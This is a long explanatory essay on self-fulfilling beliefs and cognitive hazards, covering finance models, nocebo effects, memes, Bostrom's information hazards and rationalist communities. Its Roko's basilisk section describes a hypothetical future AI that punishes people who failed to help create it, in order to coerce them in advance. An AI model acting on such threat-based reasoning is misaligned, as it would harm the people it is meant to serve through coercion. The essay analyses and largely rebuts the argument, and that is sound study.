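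Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Predictions about Halley's comet, he pointed out, have no effect on its orbit, but a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can start a run that ruins it. He thought a "reign of error" follows, because whoever started the rumour will cite the bank's failure as proof that he was right. The failure is little evidence that the bank was insolvent before the rumour, since a run ruins a sound bank about as surely as an unsound one.

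The depositors' reasoning was defensible. Even someone who knows that the bank is sound should join the queue if she expects everyone else to, so knowing the facts is not enough to protect her. Since the 1930s, the US government has largely prevented such runs by insuring deposits, which removes her reason to queue.

Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. Many white trade unionists wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes and accepted low wages. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who could not join a union or get most other jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists had helped to create these strikebreakers by excluding them, but when they saw Black workers breaking strikes, they felt that they were only reporting facts.

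If exclusion from unions caused Black workers to break strikes, the strikebreaking should have stopped where unions admitted them. Merton reported that it had virtually disappeared in those industries. He gave no figures, and the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, this is a better test than the unionists' observations, which would have been the same whether exclusion caused strikebreaking or strikebreaking caused exclusion.

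### Classifications that change the people classified

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in changes to people themselves, as well as to their circumstances. In *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006), he describes how researchers sort people into kinds and study them to help, control or imitate them. The people change in response to the attention, so the findings no longer quite describe them. Hacking called this the looping effect. He thought a science could sometimes create a kind of person who, in a certain sense, had not existed before.

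One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality. Doctors had reported few cases before the 1970s, but after a best-selling book about a patient called Sybil, American therapists diagnosed thousands. Earlier patients typically had two or three personalities, while patients in the 1980s often had more than a dozen, so doctors had to revise their description of the disorder. Without accusing the patients of faking, Hacking argued that multiple personality was not a recognised way to be a person in 1955 but had become one by 1985, when patients, families and therapists all knew how to live with it.

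Looping can also correct a classification. Gay people rejected the medical view that they were ill, organised against it, and in 1973 persuaded the American Psychiatric Association to drop homosexuality from its list of disorders.

Tsou (2025) critically examines Hacking's claim that looping makes human classifications inherently unstable. In one kind of looping, people diagnosed with depression may come to behave as the stereotype leads them to expect. But it seems unlikely that everything about a condition changes this way, since someone with severe depression may lose sleep and appetite without ever having heard the word. Histories like that of multiple personality also leave it unclear how many new cases therapists created and how many they had previously missed.

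### An option formula that came to fit

Financial markets provide better evidence because they have price records from before and after traders adopted a theory. The best-known case concerns options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a given date. It pays off if the share rises above that price, and otherwise the owner loses only what she paid for it.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, refined the argument. Suppose a trader owns an option and also borrows some of the shares and sells them. If she picks the right number of shares, a small gain on one side cancels a small loss on the other. The right number changes with the share price, so she has to keep adjusting it. If she could do so continuously and at no cost, she would face no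 risk at all, and she should then earn only what a riskless loan pays, because otherwise traders could make a certain profit. This leaves only one possible price for the option:

*C* = *S* × N(*d*₁) − *K* × e^(−*rT*) × N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*S* / *K*) + (*r* + *σ*² / 2) × *T*] / (*σ*√*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

*C* is the price of the option, *S* the price of the share, *K* the fixed price at which the option's owner may buy the share, *T* the time left in years and *r* the interest rate on a riskless loan. N(*x*) is the probability that a quantity following the bell-shaped normal curve falls below *x*. *σ* is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price fluctuates in a year. The formula doesn't include how fast investors expect the share to rise, which surprised Black and Scholes.

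If a share costs $100 and the interest rate is 5%, the formula gives an option to buy the share for $100 in a year's time a price of $10.45 when volatility is 20%, and $14.23 when it is 30%. Traders can look up every input except volatility, so they also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that matches an option's market price. An option that sells for $14.23 has an "implied volatility" of 30%. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on it that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility. Economists used this as the main test of the formula.

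The British sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit when they compared their formula with prices in a New York broker's diaries. Prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, at first fitted even worse. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, one of the first traders to use the formula found that prices on the opening day were 30 to 40% above the formula's prices. He rang Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked the figures and persuaded him that the market was wrong, and the trader asked his bank for more money so that he could sell overpriced options.

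By the late 1970s the discrepancies were too small to matter economically. MacKenzie thinks this happened partly because traders used the formula. Black sold them sheets of calculated prices, with instructions to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Each such trade tended to push the two volatilities together, which helped the formula pass its main test.

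The formula also assumed that people could trade without paying commission, borrow all the money they needed at the riskless rate and sell borrowed shares without penalty. These assumptions were far from true in 1973, and American rules limited how much anyone could borrow to buy shares. Regulators later let professional options traders borrow the full amount if they held roughly the number of shares the formula prescribed. Traders' use of the formula thus made one of its assumptions more accurate.

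MacKenzie calls this performativity, meaning that people change economic life by using a theory about it. An alternative explanation, which may seem simpler, is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned it. The opening of the exchange could also have lowered prices, because professionals now competed to sell options that brokers had previously sold to the public at high prices. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to this competition. They have a stronger case that use of the formula made implied volatilities converge, since Black told traders to make exactly the trades that would have this effect.

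Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, object that traders use a rule of thumb and change the volatility they put into it, which contradicts the theory. They add that Black, Scholes and Merton only found a new argument for a known formula. The "never" in the title is too strong for the 1970s, when some traders quoted prices straight from Black's sheets. It is closer to the truth for later practice, and MacKenzie agrees that few people now trade directly on the original model.

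Merton's rumour about the bank was false when it began, and almost any rumour of insolvency would have done the same damage. Option formulas are less interchangeable, because belief in a formula can help it fit market prices only if traders can tolerate the results of using it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the right price. Traders might have adopted it for a while, but those who bought at its prices would have lost money steadily, and others would have profited easily at their expense.

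### The crash of October 1987

Other traders who used the same theory helped make it less accurate. An investor with shares worth $35 can limit her losses by buying a put option, which gives her the right to sell them at, say, $30. But such options are expensive, and in 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that she could get much the same protection by using the theory to imitate a put, selling more and more of her shares as the price fell. By the mid-1980s many pension funds and other large investors were paying firms to do this, a service known as portfolio insurance.

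The theory assumes that an investor's own sales do not affect the price. This is nearly true for a small fund acting alone. But when many large funds follow the same instructions, a fall in prices makes them all sell, which lowers prices further and makes them sell again.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, its worst day ever. Portfolio insurers mostly used contracts that track a broader index, and those contracts fell 29%. If share prices moved as the option formula assumes, the probability of that fall would have been about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he made all the sales the method required, prices would "go to zero".

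Nobody knows how much portfolio insurance added to the crash. Other investors were selling too, and share prices also fell sharply in countries where hardly anyone used it. The change in option prices is easier to establish. Since 1987, options that protect against a large fall have had higher implied volatilities than other options on the same shares, which contradicts the formula. The difference is partly a sensible lesson from experience, because large falls are more common than the formula implies, but MacKenzie cites research that found it too big to be explained by that alone.

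A fund manager who had tested portfolio insurance on past prices in 1980 would have found that it worked well. But hardly anyone was using it when those prices were recorded, so even a flawless calculation from genuine prices could not have shown what would happen once the method became popular.

Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies published the models they used to judge packages of loans and let banks download the software. Bankers could then search for the highest-paying loans that would still earn a good rating, which in practice meant the riskiest. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the agencies' assumptions were defensible on past experience. Bankers who knew those assumptions then built securities that defaulted about a hundred times as often as one leading agency's model had predicted.

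### Long-Term Capital Management

Scholes and the younger Merton were partners in Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund that nearly went bankrupt in 1998. In *Arbitrage*, MacKenzie disagrees with the many commentators who blamed the partners' blind faith in mathematical models. The fund looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices and bet that the difference would shrink. Finding these pairs often took little mathematics. The partners also allowed for errors in their models. In five years of data, the correlations between their bets were 0.1 or less, but they calculated their risks as if the figure were about 0.3.

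One bet concerned Royal Dutch and Shell, which split their combined income in a fixed ratio. Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than this ratio justified, and the fund bet that the gap would close. During the crisis it widened to more than 17%. The gap disappeared in 2001, as the partners had expected, but by then banks had taken over the fund and wound it up.

The fund could not wait because it had borrowed so heavily. In early 1998 its investments were worth about 27 times its own capital. At that ratio, a fall of less than 2% in the value of the investments wipes out 44% of the capital, the share the fund lost in August. If the partners had held the same beliefs but borrowed far less, they could probably have held on until prices moved as they expected. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999)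 also treated excessive borrowing as the main policy issue.

MacKenzie replies that borrowing made the fund vulnerable but did not move the prices. He notes that the five biggest investment banks had borrowed about as heavily on average. He attributes the price moves to other banks and funds having copied the fund's successful strategy. When Russia defaulted on some of its debts in August 1998, some of these imitators sold, and the losses this caused made others sell too. Correlations between the fund's bets jumped to about 0.7. The partners' five years of data had misled them, much as past prices had misled portfolio insurers.

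In September the fund faced something close to a bank run. Firms that expected it to fail demanded more collateral, which brought failure closer, until 14 banks put in $3.6 billion. MacKenzie relied a good deal on interviews with the partners, who had reason to prefer an explanation that made them look careful. But the Royal Dutch bet supports their explanation, since it was soundly reasoned and still lost money when they could least afford it.

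### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Much of economic theory assumes that people look after their own interests. MacKenzie points out that using the theory has not made traders wholly selfish. The founders of the Chicago options exchange spent a lot of unpaid time on a project that would benefit everyone in the business, although a purely selfish trader would have left the work to others.

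Economics students may be more impressionable. In 1981 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. The group account produced more money in total but shared it among everybody, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. The 32 first-year economics graduate students put much less into the group account than other people did. More than a third of them either would not say what a fair contribution was or gave answers too complicated to classify.

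Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested undergraduates at Cornell University in 1993 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Economics students refused more often than other students. The gap almost vanished when the players could promise each other to cooperate. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen replied in 1996 with a test outside the laboratory. They left 64 envelopes in classrooms, each addressed, ready to post and containing $10, and counted how many came back.

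| Study | What the researchers measured | Economics students | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Ames | Share of tokens given to the group | 20% | 49% |
| Frank and colleagues | Refusals to cooperate | 60% | 39% |
| Yezer and colleagues | Envelopes returned | 56% | 31% |

The envelope results suggest that economics students may talk and play more selfishly than they behave. But with only 32 envelopes in each group, chance would often produce a difference almost as large.

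None of these comparisons can show whether studying economics changes people or whether the people who choose it already differ. Marwell and Ames compared economists with school pupils and undergraduates, who were also younger. Frank and colleagues, however, asked students at the start and end of a term what they would do with a lost envelope of money. Students in one economics class became more cynical than those in an astronomy class, but the change was smaller in a second economics class with a different teacher.

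Later researchers studied students' real decisions about giving. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked its students whether they wanted to give to two funds for students in need. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) analysed tens of thousands of these decisions and found that business students gave less often than other students from the beginning, and that the gap did not grow as they studied. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found a similar pattern among economics students at the University of Washington. But students of other subjects who took an economics course there gave less afterwards.

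Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after four different microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts, and compared them with students on an unrelated course. They found no detectable effect on selfishness in games played for money, or on how selfish the students expected other people to be.

The best evidence that teaching economics makes people more selfish comes from an experiment by John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee (2018), who randomly assigned people to a short lesson that included the assumption of self-interest. Those who took the lesson then behaved more selfishly in three of four games. Random assignment rules out selection, but they played just after being taught how a rational player would play, and may have taken the lesson as advice. Together, the studies suggest that most of the difference in selfishness between economics students and others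 comes from who chooses economics, and that any lasting effect of the teaching is small.

It is also debatable whether such an effect would make economics a cognitive hazard. A student who keeps more of her money has not necessarily judged badly. She would lose out if the theory led her to expect selfishness from people who would have cooperated, but the Massachusetts courses did not change how selfish students expected others to be.

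### Free will and cheating

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion. They gave 30 students one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, either an argument against free will or a passage that did not mention it. The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the argument against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others about 10 times. In a second experiment, with about 120 students, those who had read sentences denying free will paid themselves more for answers that nobody checked.

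The explanation seemed plausible because people who think they could not have acted otherwise may feel less responsible for what they do. Some commentators concluded that people are better off believing in free will even if it doesn't exist.

In the first experiment, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a single page of reading. But each group had only about 15 students, so the data were compatible with anything from roughly 0.1 to 1.6. Researchers repeated the experiment with 58 people as part of a large check on published psychology and found no effect. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with about 2,500 people in all and largely failed to reproduce the original findings. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested 621 people in several laboratories and found a difference in cheating of 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval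 −0.08 to 0.22).

In that last study the passage did not measurably change people's belief in free will, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when that belief changes. Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, addressed this problem in a 2022 meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the material against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. After allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that weakening the belief changed people's behaviour.

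People who permanently stop believing in free will might still behave worse, and experiments that shift the belief slightly for half an hour can't rule that out. But for years the warning about this effect rested mainly on two experiments with about 150 students in total. A claim that an idea is dangerous spreads easily when it comes with a plausible explanation, and this one spread long before anyone had tested it on enough people.

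### Symptoms that come from expecting them

Beliefs about illness have better-established effects. A nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm, the opposite of a placebo effect. In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues in Italy reported a trial in which all the men took finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, but doctors warned only some of them that it might cause sexual problems. Of the 107 men who finished the trial, 44% of those who were warned reported such problems, compared with 15% of the others. Some of the difference may come from men who noticed or mentioned problems they would otherwise have ignored.

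People can also pick up such expectations from a theory in the news. Fiona Crichton and colleagues in New Zealand showed 54 people one of two videos about infrasound, the very low-pitched sound that wind turbines produce. One video contained internet clips that blamed infrasound for illness, and the other explained why scientists doubted this. They all then sat through ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence that they believed was infrasound. Those who had seen the alarming clips reported more symptoms in both sessions.

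The British trial SAMSON shows how a nocebo effect can mislead someone who reasons carefully. It enrolled 60 people who had given up statins, drugs that lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, because of side effects such as aching muscles. Over a year they spent four months taking a statin, four taking identical dummy pills and four taking nothing, in random order, and scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 in months without pills, 15.4 on dummy pills and 16.3 on statins. Symptoms therefore rose about nine tenths as much on dummy pills as on statins.

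Before the trial, these patients had felt ill when they took the pills and better when they stopped, so the most obvious test had supported their belief. They could not have discovered their mistake without dummy pills. When the researchers showed them their own scores, half went back to taking statins. The trial recruited only people who had already had trouble with the drugs, so the proportion may be lower among other users.

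### Awareness campaigns and ordinary distress

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews suggested that campaigns to raise awareness of mental illness might be adding to the rise in reported cases. They called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They accepted that campaigns help some people recognise a disorder they have. But they argued that others may come to interpret mild or passing distress as a disorder, and that the label may then change how those people see themselves and behave.

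Suppose a girl who is nervous about speaking in class decides that she has an anxiety disorder. She starts to avoid speaking, so she never finds out that she can cope, and her fear grows. After a year she may well meet the criteria for the disorder. Her diagnosis was wrong at first, but acting on it made it right, as with Merton's rumour. If enough people do the same, the rate of reported illness rises, campaigners see a greater need for awareness, and the loop that Hacking described repeats.

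Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis for others to test. Young people may also have become more distressed for unrelated reasons, or more willing to admit it. Surveys that show rising numbers fit all of these explanations.

Dasha Sandra, Jay Olson and colleagues tested the first part of the hypothesis in a randomised trial published in 2025. They assigned 215 healthy young adults without ADHD, a disorder of attention, to one of three workshops. People who learned only about ADHD became more confident that they had it, and remained so a week later, although they did not report more symptoms. A control group that learned about sleep showed no such change. The third group learned about both ADHD and the nocebo effect. Their confidence rose only about half as much, and the rise had gone a week later. Teaching people about the nocebo effect therefore prevented part of the harm without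 withholding any information about ADHD.

School programmes provide weaker evidence about symptoms. In an Australian study of 1,071 teenagers, those who attended eight lessons based on a type of psychotherapy reported more depression and anxiety afterwards than pupils who had their normal classes, though most of the difference later faded. The schools were not assigned fully at random. The lessons also taught skills for managing emotions, which is different from teaching pupils about disorders, so they may have done harm in some other way, perhaps by making teenagers dwell on their feelings. In a British trial of more than 8,000 pupils, mindfulness lessons did no better than ordinary teaching.

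The girl in the example first adopts a label and then becomes ill because of it. The ADHD workshop led healthy people to adopt a label within an hour or so. To find out whether the label then makes people ill, researchers would have to follow them for months or years, starting with people whom clinicians had examined and found well.

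## Ideas as parasites and information as a hazard, 1976 to 2026

Ideas can become common without being true or useful, as long as people pass them on. Someone who receives a chain letter threatening bad luck, for example, may copy it and post the copies even though it does them no good. The British biologist Richard Dawkins built a theory on this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes that produce more copies of themselves become more common, and Dawkins suggested that culture has its own copied units, which he called memes, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. A meme spreads well if it lasts and people copy it often and accurately. Dawkins thought the threat of hell spreads well, even if no priest planned it, because it frightens people into believing it and teaching it to their children.

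In his 1993 essay "Viruses of the Mind", Dawkins compared religious faith to a computer virus. A virus needs a machine that copies whatever it receives and follows instructions, and he thought children come close to this because they have to learn so much from adults so quickly. He listed symptoms of infection, such as strong conviction that isn't based on evidence, and pride in believing without any. He also noted that most people have the same religion as their parents. This is weak evidence of infection, since most people also learned from their parents that the Earth is round.

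Students take much of science on trust too, so Dawkins had to explain why science is not a virus. He answered that scientists choose among ideas by asking whether they are precise and testable and whether others can repeat the results. His argument depends on how people select ideas, because true and false ones can spread in much the same way.

### Beliefs shaped at their holders' expense

In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) reserve the term "parasite" for certain systems of false belief that selection has shaped to spread at their holders' expense. They address a problem they name after the philosopher Ruth Millikan, which is how a piece of culture could come to have a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who carry it. A catchy tune, for example, spreads because people enjoy it, and calling it a parasite adds nothing to that explanation. Boudry and Hofhuis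 reject the idea that all culture consists of selfish memes. They also don't count a practice as a parasite merely because it is bad for reproduction, as contraception is, since people who use contraception usually get what they want.

Selection can do this without a designer. People change a story a little each time they tell it, and after many retellings the versions that remain are those that are easier to remember or harder to refute. Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman (2018), in *Whence pseudoscience?*, compare the result to a frog whose bright colours scare off predators, although the frog does not know it is coloured. In their example, a man stops his cancer treatment and takes useless herbal remedies instead. The belief can keep spreading even though it harms him and the person who recommended the herbs may have been sincere.

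Boudry and Hofhuis's test case is the belief in witches in early modern Europe, where courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people. Historians have long looked for someone who gained enough from the trials to explain them, but selection among beliefs offers another kind of explanation. A judge who thought that witches worked alone could convict one suspect at a time. A judge who thought that they met at night in large gatherings would ask a prisoner under torture whom she had seen there, and her answer gave him more suspects to torture. The belief in gatherings therefore produced more trials and more confessions, and the confessions persuaded other judges. The accused suffered most of the harm. The judges could no longer tell a guilty prisoner from an innocent one, but they did not suffer for this loss of judgement.

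The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *The Parasitic Meme*, also prefers to compare memes to parasites, and points out that parasites seldom kill their hosts, because they need them. If the comparison holds, the most damaging beliefs should be rare or short-lived. But the man with cancer can recommend the herbs to a dozen friends before he becomes too ill. Like the drowned sailors in Bacon's example, patients who do badly have less chance to warn anyone.

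These claims are hard to test. People often improve an idea on purpose as they pass it on, whereas genetic mutations are undirected, and nobody has found a unit of culture that researchers can count the way biologists count genes. *Comment on Boudry* (2018), a short reply in the journal *Teorema*, argues that memes are a useful way of looking at some cases within the existing disciplines but don't need a separate science. Its example is E = mc². Most people who can recite the equation barely know what it means, so explaining its fame takes psychology and sociology as well as physics. This modest view seems about right. The parasite comparison is a useful reminder that a belief may have benefited nobody, but historians still have to find out why people accepted it.

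### Are people gullible?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that minds are as easy to infect as Dawkins supposed. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people who believed whatever they heard would have been so easy to exploit that natural selection would have eliminated them. People check claims against what they already know, and check whether the speaker is competent and honest. Blancke and colleagues largely agree, but add that these checks work better on a neighbour's gossip than on immunology, because hardly anyone can follow the content of immunology and its source is a long chain of specialists.

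Mercier also argues that many odd beliefs have little effect on what people do. According to a 2016 conspiracy theory known as Pizzagate, senior Democrats were keeping children captive beneath a pizza restaurant in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free them. Other believers left the restaurant one-star reviews, though people who know where kidnapped children are would normally do more to help them.

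Some people who report such beliefs may not hold them. In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (2026), the philosopher Neil Levy reports that around a third of Americans once told pollsters that Pizzagate was probably or definitely true. He thinks many people give such answers to support their side or to amuse themselves. After Donald Trump's first inauguration, researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of his crowd and of the plainly larger one at Barack Obama's. A substantial minority of Trump's voters picked Trump's as the larger, though they are unlikely to have misread the pictures.

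During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American government survey found that 4% of people said they had drunk or gargled with bleach or other cleaning products to protect themselves. Another team repeated the survey with a larger sample and got 8%. The team also asked questions to catch unreliable answers, such as whether people had ever died of a heart attack. After the researchers removed everyone who failed these questions, twelve people remained who said they had swallowed cleaning products. Nine of them had clicked the wrong answer, two had swallowed some by accident, and one had given an implausible weight of 1,900 pounds.

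Levy and colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier surveys and one they had invented, in which the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. More than half of the people who endorsed it also said both that the coronavirus did not exist and that 5G networks were spreading it. Some of them may have ticked the same box for every theory, but that would also mean they did not hold the beliefs.

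This leaves beliefs that people clearly do act on, such as the belief that vaccines are dangerous. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) attributes them to misplaced trust. If pranksters have altered a tourist's map, she will get lost however well she reads it. Similarly, almost everyone learns about vaccines from people they trust, because they cannot run the trials themselves.

Suppose a mother using Bayes' rule has no opinion about a vaccine, so her prior probability that it is dangerous is 50%. A health agency tells her it is safe, and a family friend who is a nurse tells her it is not. She thinks the nurse is right about such things 80% of the time and the agency 55%. The nurse's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, in favour of danger, and the agency's has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, in favour of safety. Her odds that the vaccine is dangerous become 4 / 1.2, or roughly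 3.3 to 1, a probability of about 77%. If she swapped the two reliability figures, an equally correct calculation would make her about 77% sure that it was safe.

Levy concludes that it would do more good to clean up people's sources, for example by making it harder for non-experts to look like experts, than to teach critical thinking. But the mother may have got her low opinion of the agency from a theory that health officials take bribes. If so, the theory determined the figures in her calculation, and it will keep doing so whenever the agency speaks. Levy says that trust is rational only while people stay alert to signs that a source is unreliable, but a theory like this determines in advance which signs she looks for. So Levy may be right about her reasoning, and the theory may still be at fault.

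### Bostrom's catalogue

Dawkins and his successors were concerned with beliefs that they thought false. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead asked how true information could do harm. He classified the possibilities by the form the information takes, from detailed data to a bare idea or a bad example, and by its effects, which include helping an enemy, ruining a market and spoiling a film. The class closest to cognitive hazards is what Bostrom calls risks of irrationality and error. Four of its seven members matter most here.

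| Type of hazard | How true information does harm | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | It combines with a person's false beliefs or partial knowledge | A believer learns that his scripture tells him to drink sea water |
| Biasing | It sets off or strengthens a bias | A number on a wheel of fortune shifts people's guesses about how many countries Africa has |
| De-biasing | It removes a bias that was doing some good | Inventors who knew their real chances might never start |
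| Neuropsychological | It affects the brain because of how the brain happens to be built | A flashing scene in a 1997 cartoon sent 685 Japanese children to hospital |

In the sea-water example, Bob believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands. He does not know that one verse says "Thou shalt drink sea water". If a friend shows him the verse, he will drink. The friend has told him something true, that the scripture contains this command, and it harms him only because he already had faith in the scripture.

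The voltage setting was a biasing hazard for Barnes because knowing it made him miscount the flashes. Bostrom mentions blinding, the same remedy Langmuir used.

Bostrom excludes false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. His typology therefore omits most of the theories that have misled scientists. N-rays did not exist and Lysenko was wrong about heredity, so neither theory is an information hazard, however much damage it did to its adopters. Bob's case is a partial exception. The true information that the scripture recommends sea water counts as a hazard, but his false belief that the scripture is always right does not, even though it is mostly responsible for the harm.

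Hiding the verse would therefore protect Bob only until he found another harmful one. Telling him what sea water does to the kidneys might protect him better. Bostrom accepts that when partial information causes the danger, the best response may be to supply more. He offers no general rule for identifying a dangerous ideology. The American civil rights movement had an ideology too, and a call to abolish slavery was radical when slavery was normal, so neither trait is enough to show that a movement is dangerous.

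### "Cognitohazard" and the quarrel over words

Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, soon narrowed Bostrom's term, using "infohazard" to mean only information that harms whoever learns it. They had fiction in mind as much as philosophy. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image kills people who look at it. The SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write about an imaginary agency that locks up dangerous objects, uses "cognitohazard" for things that harm anyone who perceives or knows about them.

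In February 2020 a member of the forum proposed borrowing that word for real information that harms the person who knows it. The post originally suggested "memetic hazard", but a reader objected that this term should mean an idea that is dangerous because of how it spreads and changes. Others thought that "memetic hazard" was already established, or preferred "direct information hazard" or "knowledge hazard". The post gave the mild example that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of sweets, a fact that is harmful only to people who like sweets.

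LessWrong's members never settled how to use the term "information hazard". The site's page on the subject lists a 2021 post arguing that the concept mainly makes sense where people are in conflict. It also lists a July 2022 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, asked people not to use "infohazard" for information that is destructive to everyone collectively. Some members now use "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous to let out. The distinction matters in practice because a person can be asked to keep quiet about a weapon for other people's sake, but if information endangers only the reader, the reader has a fair claim to decide whether to take the risk.

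### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that was supposed to endanger anyone who understood it. It concerns a very powerful future AI that wants to do good and would therefore like to have been built sooner. Such an AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped create it. If people in 2010 foresaw the punishment, fear would make them help. People who had never heard the argument could not respond to the threat, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical beast that kills with its gaze.

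Roko's argument drew on Yudkowsky's work in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. On Yudkowsky's account, two agents who can predict each other well enough may have reason to cooperate, or to threaten each other, even if they can never communicate. Roko applied this idea to a person in the present and an AI decades in the future.

Decision theorists who have looked at the argument mostly reject it. The AI's position can be written as a sum:

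gain from punishing = help from people who gave in to the threat − cost of punishing those who did not

By the time the AI exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped, and it uses up resources, so on the ordinary view of rational choice the AI should not do it. Roko's argument requires the AI to punish them anyway, because people had predicted that it would. But nobody in 2010 could predict the choices of an unbuilt mind in any detail, so what they imagined did not depend on what the AI would really do. If people make a habit of ignoring such threats, the policy also brings the AI no extra help, and carrying out the punishment still uses resources. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people who gave in. Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point about gods who might reward unbelievers.

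Yudkowsky reacted angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He later said he had never thought the argument worked, but had worried about improved versions. He also said that nobody should publish something they believe will hurt whoever reads it. A few readers reported nightmares. The ban also covered rebuttals, so frightened readers could not easily find them on the forum whose members were best able to write them.

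Outsiders took the deletion as a sign that the forum believed the argument. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the argument the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and it has since appeared in songs and television programmes. Bostrom had warned in 2011 that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The basilisk is a good story and might have become famous anyway, but it would have been a much poorer story if the post had stayed up and readers had refuted it in the comments.

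### Disorientation among people who worried about AI

If Mercier is right, most people are partly protected from strange ideas because they do not act on them. Some of the people around LessWrong tried to do without this protection. They called themselves rationalists, and many had come together through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think better. They admired people who worked out what followed from an argument and then acted on it.

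Anna Salamon helped run the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which held workshops on reasoning. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) describes conversations over twelve years with a few hundred people who were coming to believe that AI might soon transform or end human life. She guesses that this often unsettled them more than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer buy a hot chocolate without wondering whether the money should go to something important. Others sat on a beach with friends because rest was on their to-do list, but could not see the point of the conversation. Some began to doubt that honesty mattered when so much was at stake.

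Salamon begins with the religious comparison. Most religious people and most atheists think they should get out of bed in the morning. But someone brought up to think that God wants them to get up may be at a loss for a while when they stop believing in God, because they have lost their reason for getting up, even though they still should. Similarly, people who had been honest for small everyday reasons could find that those reasons looked trivial next to the fate of humanity, and they had not yet thought of any others.

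She also blames her own side. People arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as dismissing anything that sounds absurd or saying "I don't know" when they lack proper evidence. These habits also stop people from thinking about AI, so Yudkowsky's essays deliberately weakened some of them and the workshops weakened others. Someone who has learned to override the feeling that an idea is absurd may find it harder to reject the next absurd idea. Salamon knew from tutoring mathematics that a teacher can miss such damage, because she had unconsciously trained her students to look as though they understood her.

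All this rests on Salamon's impressions alone, and she had no comparison group. Kaj Sotala, who replied to her post, recognised most of the symptoms but thought the arguments had triggered feelings he already had. He had long felt worthless and excessively responsible for others, and a suicidal friend could set off the same reasoning as an argument about AI. He got better by dealing with those feelings. He added that people who feel this way may be especially drawn to a system that promises to tell them how to think and act correctly, which would be a selection effect. Another reader, Ben Pace, had been through much of what Salamon described and regarded it as a passing stage in a change that had greatly improved his life.

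### Harmful groups among the rationalists

A small number of rationalists had a much worse time. Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, interviewed ten people connected with several groups that had gone wrong. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of them, which made people willing to talk but may also have affected who was asked and what they said. Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs had mainly caused the trouble, and that isolation and bullying had made it worse.

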